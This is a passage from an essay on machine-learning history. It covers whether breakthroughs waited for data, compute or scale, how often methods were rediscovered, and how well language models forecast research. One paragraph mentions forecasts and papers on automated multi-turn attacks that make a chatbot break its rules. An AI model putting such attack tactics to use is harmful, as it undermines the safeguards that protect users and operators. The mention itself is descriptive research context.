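| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Recordings of newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
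| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
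| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |

The algorithms behind the breakthroughs were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that such algorithms often go unused until someone assembles a large, good dataset, and that putting datasets first might speed up progress tenfold.

The averages are correct, but they can't support that conclusion. All six cases are successes, so they can't be used to estimate how many large datasets appeared and led to no breakthrough. Some of the dataset ages also reflect how teams organize their work. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the result, so the age of zero mostly shows that the company collected data when it was ready to use it. The Atari "dataset" was software for running games that were already decades old.

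The choice of which algorithm to date is just as flexible. GoogLeNet's is 25 years old if we count from LeCun, 35 if we count from Fukushima, and new if we count from its own arrangement of layers. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls that hidden Markov models competed in a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, which would roughly double the first age in the table. He also attributes Deep Blue's win to massive search on special hardware, with learning playing little part. If so, the lack of a collection of grandmaster games probably wasn't what had held computer chess back.

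The most serious problem is that the table has no column for hardware. AlexNet's graphics cards went on sale in 2010, the same year as the contest's photo collection, and dropout was newer than both. Judged by age, all three are good candidates for the missing ingredient. The last one to arrive will always look decisive, but the comparison doesn't test whether the others would have been enough without it.

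Wissner-Gross also predicted that, given the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write creative works and pass standard exams within a few years. Machines did learn to do both, but a lack of data had not been the main obstacle. They learned mostly from text that was already on the web, and the models that did it used the Transformer, which did not exist when he wrote. Training GPT-3 also took over 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

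### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explains the same history by the growth in compute. He argues that researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision. This helps, but only for a while. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the handcrafted ones. On this view, convolutional networks caught on late because they needed more compute than researchers had, and hand-designed vision systems were the sensible choice until that compute was available.

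The history of convolutional networks mostly supports Sutton's lesson, but convolution is itself a piece of built-in knowledge, since it assumes that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately designed their network around what they knew of the task. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few such assumptions that modern systems keep. That is fair, but it makes his lesson a matter of degree. The lesson also doesn't let researchers predict which general method will succeed.

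Hooker's account differs in treating the kind of hardware available as partly an accident. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors handle instructions mostly one after another and pass all their data through a narrow channel to memory, so they are poorly suited to multiplying large matrices. Attempts to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s failed because there were too few customers, whereas GPUs sold because people wanted better video games. Hooker notes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and that a project the following year did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

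Each of the two readings explains part of AlexNet's speed-up. The factor of 3,000 from Moore's law reflects the steady fall in the cost of computation that Sutton describes, while much of the remaining factor of 500 came from a chip that the games industry had paid for. Without demand for realistic game graphics, the success of convolutional networks might have been delayed by another decade or more.

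Hooker's stronger claim, that worse ideas can win because they suit the available hardware, is much harder to check. The capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how an object's parts fit together, may have lost for this reason. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. However, nobody knows whether it would have beaten convolutional networks on hardware that suited it, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are difficult to model. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry, that chips designed around Transformers could leave rival designs, such as diffusion models for text, without efficient hardware.

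### Gains that appear only at scale

An idea can also wait for decades because it is of little or no use on small computers and becomes valuable only on large ones. Residual connections, for example, hardly improved ResNet's accuracy until the network was deep enough. When Karpathy shrank an image Transformer to the size of the 1989 digit network, it did worse than the convolutional design.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much of the progress in language models is of this kind. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. They let a method's gain vary with the amount of compute instead of assuming it is fixed.

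Researchers undid the improvements in a small Transformer one at a time, such as its type of normalization or how it marks word positions. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7 over an LSTM, the recurrent network that Transformers replaced, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Published estimates for changes the researchers did not test, including mixture of experts and better data, would raise the total to about 76.

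The group then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each. With C as the number of training operations, and after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, the curves are

LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early Transformer: loss = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The larger exponent means the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. By these curves, a Transformer trained with 10¹⁶ operations matches an LSTM trained with about 14 times as many. That factor roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the group takes as typical of notable models in 2023.

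The group splits its own total for 2023, 3,360, into three factors. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between model size and data, as Hoffmann's group recommended in 2022, contributes 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, it is fairest to compare their logarithms, and on that scale the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the progress.

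These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is for about 100,000 times as many. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and because the experiments limited the LSTM's backward sweep to 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the Transformer. The finding that Transformers improve faster with scale seems solid, since tests on speech showed the same thing, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

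Ho and colleagues had earlier arrived at a far smaller share for the Transformer. They collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which algorithms improve at a steady rate each year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a total gain of about 22,000, although they warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. They put the Transformer's contribution at 7.2, with a plausible range from 3.3 to 45.7, which is only about 20% of the total on the logarithmic scale. (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with an estimate of 60, but that number resembles one of 61 that Ho's group quotes from Hernandez and Brown's work on translation.)

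Much of the disagreement comes from the formulas. Ho's group assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the Transformer's gain hardly changes with compute, going from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Any advantage that grew with scale would show up as general progress over time, because models were getting bigger every year. Ho's group also tried formulas with changing exponents that fitted the data nearly as well, so the published results alone can't show whether the advantage grows with scale. Gundlach's group has the better method for testing this, since it trained both designs under controlled conditions, but Ho's group worked with models much closer to the sizes that matter.

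If gains do grow with scale, some old ideas waited because people tested them at small scale and correctly found that they didn't help. Gundlach's curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at a few trillion operations, and the LSTM is better below that point. The crossing is only suggestive, because the group fitted the curves to runs thousands of times larger. But LeCun's group used less than a trillion operations for its digit reader in 1989. A researcher who invented the Transformer that year, tested it with a similar amount of computation and went back to recurrent networks would probably have read the evidence correctly.

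## How often breakthroughs were rediscoveries

When an idea goes unused for decades, the people who finally use it may have read about it or worked it out again themselves. Sociologists have tried for over a century to measure how often researchers find the same thing independently. Their estimates range from two in ten thousand to "almost all", mostly because they counted different things and looked in different places. The answer for machine learning also depends largely on what is counted and where one looks.

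### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, and don't depend on any one inventor. By 1961 Merton had collected 264 such cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later found 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the law professor Mark Lemley, argues from such surveys that independent teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

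Critics have long objected that many of the discoveries grouped together on these lists were not really the same. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, reports the complaint that some cases fit the idea much better than others. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives several doubtful cases. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval invented different types of steam turbine in the 1880s. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently began by taking apart a sample of Goodyear's.

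In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test that counts a discovery only if it was the central message of each person's work. By this test, Linnainmaa probably wouldn't count as an inventor of neural-network training, because the central message of his thesis was about rounding errors.

A more basic flaw is that the lists contain only multiples. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove two people can have the same idea, but can't be used to work out how often that happens, because nobody counted the ideas that only one person had.

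### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way around this in 1963. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Several people will grab the same apple in some cases, and nobody will touch some of the others. Simonton developed this picture into a model of discovery, in which the number of people who independently find an idea follows a Poisson distribution. That is the pattern we get when many people each have a small, separate chance of success. If μ is the average number of finders per idea, the probability that an idea has exactly k finders is

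P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

With an average of one finder per idea (μ = 1), about 37% of ideas have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have more than one. So 63% are found, and 42% of those (26 out of 63) are multiples. With μ equal to 2, only 14% of ideas go unfound, and 69% of the rest are multiples. In this model, multiples are common even though who finds what is entirely a matter of chance.

Price compared the apple tree with Merton's list:

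| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 ideas, with μ = 1 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The totals agree at 264, but this means little because we can choose the number of apples to make them agree. The fit is good up to four finders and bad after that. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's list, Simonton's list and two more recent datasets, and concluded that the Poisson model is wrong. Branching processes (the mathematics of family trees) are an example from the tail. Simkin and Roychowdhury count at least six rediscoveries of them since the mid-nineteenth century. If μ were 1 for every idea, only about one found idea in 7,600 would have seven or more finders.

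A likely reason for the long tail is that μ varies, since many people pursue some ideas and almost nobody pursues others. Suppose μ is 1.9 for half of all ideas and 0.1 for the rest. The average is still 1, but 60% of found ideas are now multiples, and nearly all of those come from the popular half. We can therefore learn very little about any particular idea from a single percentage for all ideas.

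The basic model also assumes, unrealistically, that people never hear of each other's results, and we can't learn much from it about the ideas nobody found. Simonton later simulated several versions, some of which let scientists learn of one another's successes and failures. The versions produced the same distribution of doubles, triples and so on, but different numbers of ideas that everyone had missed.

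My main objection is simpler.

 The 42% comes from the curve and not from any count, because Merton's list has no singles to check it against.

### Measured rates

To measure how often more than one person has the same idea, researchers need a sample that also includes ideas only one person had. Clancy reviews several such studies, and Potter did another by checking the histories of 190 entries in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions.

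| Sample | What counted as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million US patents, from about 1996 to 2012 | The patent office ruled on a dispute over who was first | 0.02% |
| 1,947 scientists, surveyed in 1966 | Someone else had already published their current project | 1.2% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| 3,488 new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% |
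| 190 historic inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one success or near-success | 38% |
| The same 190 inventions | Also serious attempts and workable descriptions | 55% |

Clancy doubles the 1966 figure to about 2.5%, assuming that the average scientist was halfway through a project. The figure for new terms is probably too high, since it includes authors who used their own new term in two papers. A rate of 2% or 3% therefore seems reasonable for ordinary research.

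Potter's rates are probably much higher because Wikipedia's list covers only inventions with a profound and lasting effect, and important problems attract more people. Celebrated machine learning methods resemble those inventions more than they resemble the average protein. But Potter's rates also depend on what he counts. The share rises from 38% to 55% partly because he includes descriptions such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials of the time.

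Clancy calculates that if an idea goes unpublished and someone else has a 2% or 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 33% to 46% chance that somebody will within 20 years. An unread thesis is much like an unpublished one, so we can apply this to backpropagation. A 3% annual rate gives about half a rediscovery on average over the 16 years from Linnainmaa's thesis to the 1986 paper. In fact, Werbos, Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group all published the method in that time, so the average rate is too low for an idea that several people needed.

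### Twins in the citation record

Two studies from 2025 search for multiples automatically, using the pattern of citations between papers. Li and colleagues look for papers that displaced the same older work. They use a disruption index,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. From more than 40 million journal articles, the group selected 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. When several of them had the same most-cited reference, the group treated them as sibling breakthroughs. It concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable.

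That conclusion is too strong, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. To show that the new papers address the same problem as the old ones, the group reports that a high-D paper shares a field with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. But researchers mostly cite their own field, so random pairs are a very weak comparison. One of the group's main examples is also doubtful. The group treats Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data.

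*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can also fall sharply when two papers reporting the same discovery cite each other. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other. Those citations alone lowered one paper's D from 0.80 to −0.64, because almost everyone who cited one paper also cited the other. A search for high values of D will therefore tend to miss such pairs.

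Kim and colleagues give every paper a "past" vector for the work it drew on and a "future" vector for the work that drew on it. They train the vectors to predict which papers appear near each other along chains of citations, using the same softmax of dot products as attention. If later researchers use two papers in the same way, the papers' future vectors end up close together. Among physics papers, the group found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose future vectors were closest to each other. They then checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 reported independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 belonged to discoveries that the same authors had spread over several papers, and 16 fit neither category.

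This is good evidence that the method finds real twins, but 34 out of 80 isn't the rate of simultaneous discovery in physics, because the method had already picked out likely pairs. It also couldn't have found most of the cases in machine learning, because it requires both papers to come from the same year and works badly for papers with few citations, as forgotten ones usually are. Li and colleagues also leave out conference papers, which include the original papers on ResNet, GANs and the Transformer.

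### Papers that nobody cites, and papers that wake up

Rediscovery requires people not to know the older work, so it should be more common in a field whose researchers read few older papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of natural language processing (NLP), uses the term "citational amnesia" for the tendency not to cite enough good, relevant work more than a few years old. *Forgotten Knowledge* concedes that nobody can measure this directly, because experts would have to judge which work is good and relevant, and how much of it is enough to cite. Researchers measure the age of the references instead.

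Across computer science, citations to papers more than ten years old rose by 39% between 1990 and 2013, according to a study summarised in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). The study attributed the rise to easier access to papers online, much as Garfield had hoped in 1983. NLP followed the same trend until 2014, but in a collection of more than 70,000 NLP papers, citations to old work dropped abruptly from 2015.

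Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. In the AI subfields, the average age of a reference fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to the pace of research rather than to a bias against old work.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose researchers picked their references at random from everything published so far. If a field's output has long grown by a fraction g each year, the average age of its papers is about 1/g years. Growth of 8% a year gives an average of about 12 years, and growth of 14% gives about 7. So faster growth alone could roughly halve the age of references, with no change in how carefully anyone reads. An old paper would still be harder to notice among many new ones, but we can't tell from these studies whether anyone later reinvented its contents.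 The recent drop also can't explain the best-documented rediscoveries, which date from the 1980s.

Other researchers have studied "sleeping beauties", papers that get few citations for years and then a great many. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues scored about 22 million papers on how well they fit this pattern. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to those in its peak year. They took the amount by which each year's citations fell below the line, divided it by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten scores 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90, while one whose citations rise steadily along the line scores 0. The group found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and many of the highest-scoring papers became widely cited in a field other than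 their own.

Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarise many measurements with a few numbers, took off about a century after it was published. By then statisticians had used the method for decades, often having learned it from Harold Hotelling's 1933 version. A long delay in citations therefore doesn't prove that a field had forgotten an idea.

A sleeping paper's awakening is also nearly the opposite of strict rediscovery, because its citations rise when people find the paper itself. If people instead reinvent its contents, they and their followers may cite only the new version, and the old paper can remain rarely cited.

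### Counting the machine learning cases

None of these studies measures rediscovery in machine learning directly, so the best available evidence is a count of known cases. The table below covers 24 methods and findings. Seventeen are the parts of DeepSeek's model, and the others are Hopfield networks, GANs, linear attention, convolutional networks, scaling laws, step-by-step prompts and in-context learning. The loosest rule for counting a rediscovery accepts any precursor that shares at least a principle. The middle rule requires the same computation or a special case. The strict rule also requires that the later authors didn't know of the earlier work.

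| Cases | Any precursor | Same computation or special case | Strict rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, Hopfield networks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention, attention sink, linear attention, GANs, step-by-step prompts | 5 | 5 | Unclear |
| Residual connections, convolutional networks, tokens from merged pairs, balanced mixing of paths, Adam, Muon, learning from checked answers, scaling laws | 8 | 8 | 0 |
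| Rotated positions, normalization, gated layers, mixture of experts, bias to balance experts, predicting several tokens, low-precision training, distillation, in-context learning | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 24 (100%) | 15 (63%) | 2 to 7 (8% to 29%) |

Every breakthrough counts as a rediscovery under the loosest rule. Even in-context learning does, because Hochreiter's group had trained an LSTM to learn from its input in 2001. The rule therefore can't distinguish old ideas from new ones, and the 100% mostly shows how easy it is to find an older idea with something in common.

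The middle figure of 63% depends on a few debatable entries. Attention counts as a rediscovery because of kernel regression, which lacks the learned matrices that people wanted attention for. GANs count only because of Olli Niemitalo's 2010 blog post, which was public but isn't a publication in the usual sense. Without those two, the share falls to 54%.

Under the strict rule, most of the 15 close matches don't count as rediscoveries, because the later researchers cited the older method or one derived from it. Two still count, though Hopfield's is only a probable rediscovery of Amari's storage method. In the five unclear cases, nobody has established what the later researchers had read. If all five were rediscoveries, the share would be 29%, but that seems unlikely because, for instance, the averaging formula behind attention is routinely taught in statistics courses.

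The choice of list matters just as much. For the 17 parts of DeepSeek's model alone, the middle rule gives 53% and the strict rule 6% to 18%. For a list of only five inventions that people have publicly fought over (backpropagation, residual connections, attention, GANs and Hopfield networks), the middle rule would give 100% and the strict rule 40% to 80%. Anyone who knows the subject mainly through its disputes will therefore think rediscovery is far more common than it is.

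The sample is also small. Even if the 24 cases were a random sample, two rediscoveries would be compatible with a true rate from 1% to 27%. The best estimate is that more than half of the field's well-known methods already had a close form in print, and that perhaps one in ten was a strict rediscovery.

### Which way the errors run

All 24 cases are successes, so they can't show how many old ideas never succeeded. Historians have also studied some cases much more than others. Olazaran interviewed most of the people involved in backpropagation, but nobody seems to have asked the engineers who use a bias to balance the load among experts whether they had read DeSieno's 1988 paper. More interviews could turn some of the unclear cases into rediscoveries, or show that the later researchers already knew the older work.

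Hindsight probably inflates the middle column. A reader who knows the Transformer can pick out the one equation that matters in a 1991 paper and rename its symbols, but a reader in 1991 had no reason to choose that equation over the others. One partial check is whether anyone at the time proposed the later use. Werbos did so for backpropagation in the early 1970s, but nobody in the 1960s is known to have proposed using kernel regression to translate sentences.

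Missing documents, by contrast, make the count too low. Some work is never published. The British mathematician Clifford Cocks devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973 at a government agency, which kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977. Other work is published but inaccessible to many researchers. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, Diaconis learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. A search confined to well-known literature in English will miss precursors of this kind in machine learning too.

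The strict rule also has a weakness, because it often relies on what researchers say about themselves. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography calls a scientist indifferent to priority, a priority fight will probably appear a few pages later. In one of his examples, Harvey Cushing calls the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, the same book quotes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years. Rumelhart's roundabout derivation at least supports his account, but the evidence for Hopfield is mainly a missing citation.

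## Can the next breakthrough be picked out of the existing literature?

More than half of machine learning's well-known methods seem to have been published in a similar form before they became famous. But a reader's chance of picking the next one out of old papers depends on the share of neglected ideas that become breakthroughs. That share can be tiny even if every breakthrough had a precursor, so the existence of precursors doesn't show that a careful reader could have named past breakthroughs in advance or could name the next one today.

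### One idea in a hundred

Suppose a field has ten breakthroughs in a decade, and all ten had precursors among 1,000 neglected ideas. A neglected idea picked at random still had only a 1% chance of being one of those precursors. If 63% of the breakthroughs had close precursors, as in the count of 24 cases, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

The figure of 1,000 is illustrative and probably too low. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 98,000 AI papers that researchers posted online in two years. Most papers apply, test or refine something and contain no idea that could change the field. But if even one in 50 contains such an idea, that adds about 1,000 candidates a year. With ten breakthroughs a decade, each candidate would have a 0.1% chance of being one.

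If 1% of ideas become breakthroughs, the odds against any one idea are 99 to 1. To reach even odds, a reader would need a sign that is 99 times as common among future breakthroughs as among other ideas. Early experimental results are rarely that informative, especially for methods whose advantage appears only at scale. Independent discovery by several groups looks more promising, since three groups arrived at versions of attention within months of each other. But nobody seems to have counted how often several groups converge on an idea that never becomes a breakthrough, so we can't say how strong this sign is.

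Knowing which obstacle is holding a field back probably helps most. If 20 of the 1,000 ideas address that obstacle and one of them works, each of the 20 has a 5% chance. In the summer of 2015, people who wanted deeper networks knew that training broke down with depth, and highway networks would have been on any sensible shortlist of remedies. But a shortlist only helps if it includes the remedy, which may have been published as a solution to a different problem. Widrow knew exactly what was stopping him from training hidden layers in the 1960s, but the equations he needed were in papers about steering aircraft.

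### Old ideas that came back and stalled

Histories of machine learning include many old ideas that eventually succeeded. Failed revivals get much less attention, and no systematic count of them seems to exist. Two well-known cases show how similar successful and failed revivals can look at the start.

The capsule network goes back to a 1981 paper by Hinton on how a vision system could describe an object's shape independently of the viewer's position. An ordinary unit outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a vector that also describes the position and angle of the part it has found. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule each predict where the whole face should be, and the network reports a face if their predictions agree. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton got this to work well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25% compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network.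 On digits stretched and rotated in ways absent from training, the capsule network was right 79% of the time, compared with 66% for a convolutional network.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, though, a combination of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, while a single residual network had reached 6.61% two years earlier. Capsules have been little used since, perhaps partly because they run badly on GPUs.

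Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have an even older source. In 1957 the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Multiplication is an easy example, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and the right-hand side needs only sums, differences, squares and a fixed scaling. Hecht-Nielsen connected the theorem with neural networks in 1987. Two years later Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called it irrelevant to them, because the one-variable functions it requires can be too jagged to learn.

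Ziming Liu and colleagues revived the idea in 2024. They replaced the single weight on each connection of an ordinary network with an adjustable smooth curve, and stacked more layers than the theorem uses. Their networks were very accurate on small scientific problems but trained about ten times more slowly than ordinary ones with the same number of weights. Runpeng Yu and colleagues then compared the two designs with equal numbers of weights or equal computation. Ordinary networks did better on images, text and sound, while the new ones did better only at fitting symbolic formulas.

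Both revivals were based on an old principle, had capable people working on them and produced a striking result on a small problem. Both would have met any criteria drawn from the history of backpropagation. Hinton's persistence doesn't help identify breakthroughs either, since he was right to persist with neural networks but has so far been wrong about capsules.

Neglected ideas can succeed decades later. The median lag for the parts of DeepSeek's model was 27 years, and convolutional networks looked marginal to most vision researchers in 2005. It's therefore hard to tell, even in hindsight, which neglected ideas have failed and which may still succeed.

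### Can models guess what researchers will do next?

Language models are trained on far more papers than any person has read, so several groups have used them to test how much of a new paper can be predicted from earlier ones. The results depend heavily on how exact the prediction has to be.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent papers on a topic, such as medical imaging, and asked for five ideas. They searched for matches among the papers posted over the next four months. They did this for 52 topics at 12 dates each, or 624 rounds. A second model scored each possible match from 0 to 3 on its problem, its method and how specifically the paper carried out the predicted idea.

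At least one of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched a later paper in 49% of rounds when it read recent abstracts, and in 76% when it read only a one-paragraph summary of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, reached 95% with the summary. These rates overstate how predictable the next few months of research are, because the average round offered 313 papers to match, and a vague enough forecast will match something. In a separate check that ignored the outcomes, the researchers found that the small model's forecasts were broader than GPT-4.1's, but they couldn't determine how much of its advantage came from that.

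One forecast from October 2024 proposed an automated search for ways to make a chatbot break its rules over several turns of conversation, using planned tactics. The judge accepted one paper as a match for the forecast, though its system only chose among seven known attacks, and rejected another paper on the same problem whose system discovered its own tactics. The forecast had the general direction right for both papers, but they differed in how their systems got their tactics, which is what a researcher would have called the idea.

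Scores drop when the target is one particular paper. Ajith and colleagues gave models a paper's most influential references, about three on average, and asked for its title and abstract. They scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a paraphrase of the real abstract. Given these references, GPT-5 did best, averaging 5.64. Submitting one of the references at random scored 4.31, so GPT-5 closed less than a quarter of the gap between that baseline and a score of 10. Letting it search the earlier literature raised its score only to 5.86.

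Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, supplied the whole bibliography. They took 643 recent papers, including 120 that a leading machine learning conference had selected for talks, and removed every reference that did not predate the paper. Each model saw the remaining titles and abstracts and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's actual idea. These are the percentages that matched:

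| System | Machine learning | Average of six fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 7.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| Four models reviewing and selecting together | 22.9% | 36.0% |

Machine learning was the hardest field for all seven models tested. The group approach had at least one match among its five hypotheses for 40.1% of machine learning papers, compared with 38.9% for the best single model. It looks much better when all matches are counted, mostly because it found more matches for papers that a single model could already match. The comparison also favors the group, which chose its five hypotheses from 20 and let its members revise them.

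A success rate near 40% with five guesses is impressive, and memory probably doesn't explain most of it. 19.7% of the group's hypotheses still matched on machine learning papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. However, Chen and colleagues haven't yet checked their model judges against human judges.

A paper's bibliography is also a strong hint about its idea. Researchers decide what to cite once they have the idea, so their reference list picks out the few dozen relevant papers from hundreds of thousands. A forecaster has to make that selection without knowing the idea. The hard part of proposing backpropagation in 1986 was knowing that Rosenblatt's book, the Widrow–Hoff rule and Bryson's control papers belonged together. Anyone given those three as a reading list might well have proposed it.

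Every target in these tests was also a paper that someone later wrote. Recovering a paper's idea doesn't show that a model could tell whether the idea would matter.

### Which of two ideas will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, directly tested how well experts and a language model judge research ideas. They described two methods for the same goal, taken from the same published paper, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and took each group's majority vote as its answer. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older comparisons and let it search for papers from before the test period.

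| Judge | 45 language-processing pairs | Full test of 1,585 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | |
| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | | About 52% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 64.4% | 77.0% |

The experts did no better than guessing, even though most had published on the topic they judged. The model got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%) and the experts got 22 (48.9%), a difference that could easily be luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The full test is much better evidence that a model can learn this skill. On ideas from 35 unpublished projects, which no model could have memorized, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

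In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a model with 8 billion weights picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which made the task easier.

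Suppose a judge scores the reader's 1,000 neglected ideas, ten of which are future breakthroughs, and the scores of the breakthroughs and of the other ideas follow bell curves of equal width. If the judge scores a breakthrough above a random other idea 77% of the time, the ten highest-scoring ideas will include about one breakthrough. Each of those ten then has about a 9% chance of being a breakthrough, compared with 1% for an idea picked at random. With 64% accuracy the chance is between 3% and 4%, and even with 90% accuracy fewer than three of the ten choices would be right.

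Nine per cent is a big improvement on 1% and would be useful to a research manager, but it is probably too optimistic for old ideas. These models were trained on methods that researchers had finished, tuned and published using the benchmarks and computers of the day. A model trained in the same way on the small experiments of 1989 would probably have ranked recurrent networks above Transformers. The experts who dismissed backpropagation made much the same kind of judgement.

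### Searching the archive with AI

AI systems could also change the odds by removing the need to choose among old ideas. If a system can read every old paper and test every idea, a 1% success rate is acceptable.

Reading the literature is the easier half of the task. A model can read a Finnish or German thesis as readily as an English paper, so anyone who asks the right question is more likely to find a result like Linnainmaa's. Models also draw on earlier work without being asked. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written proposals and papers. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step).

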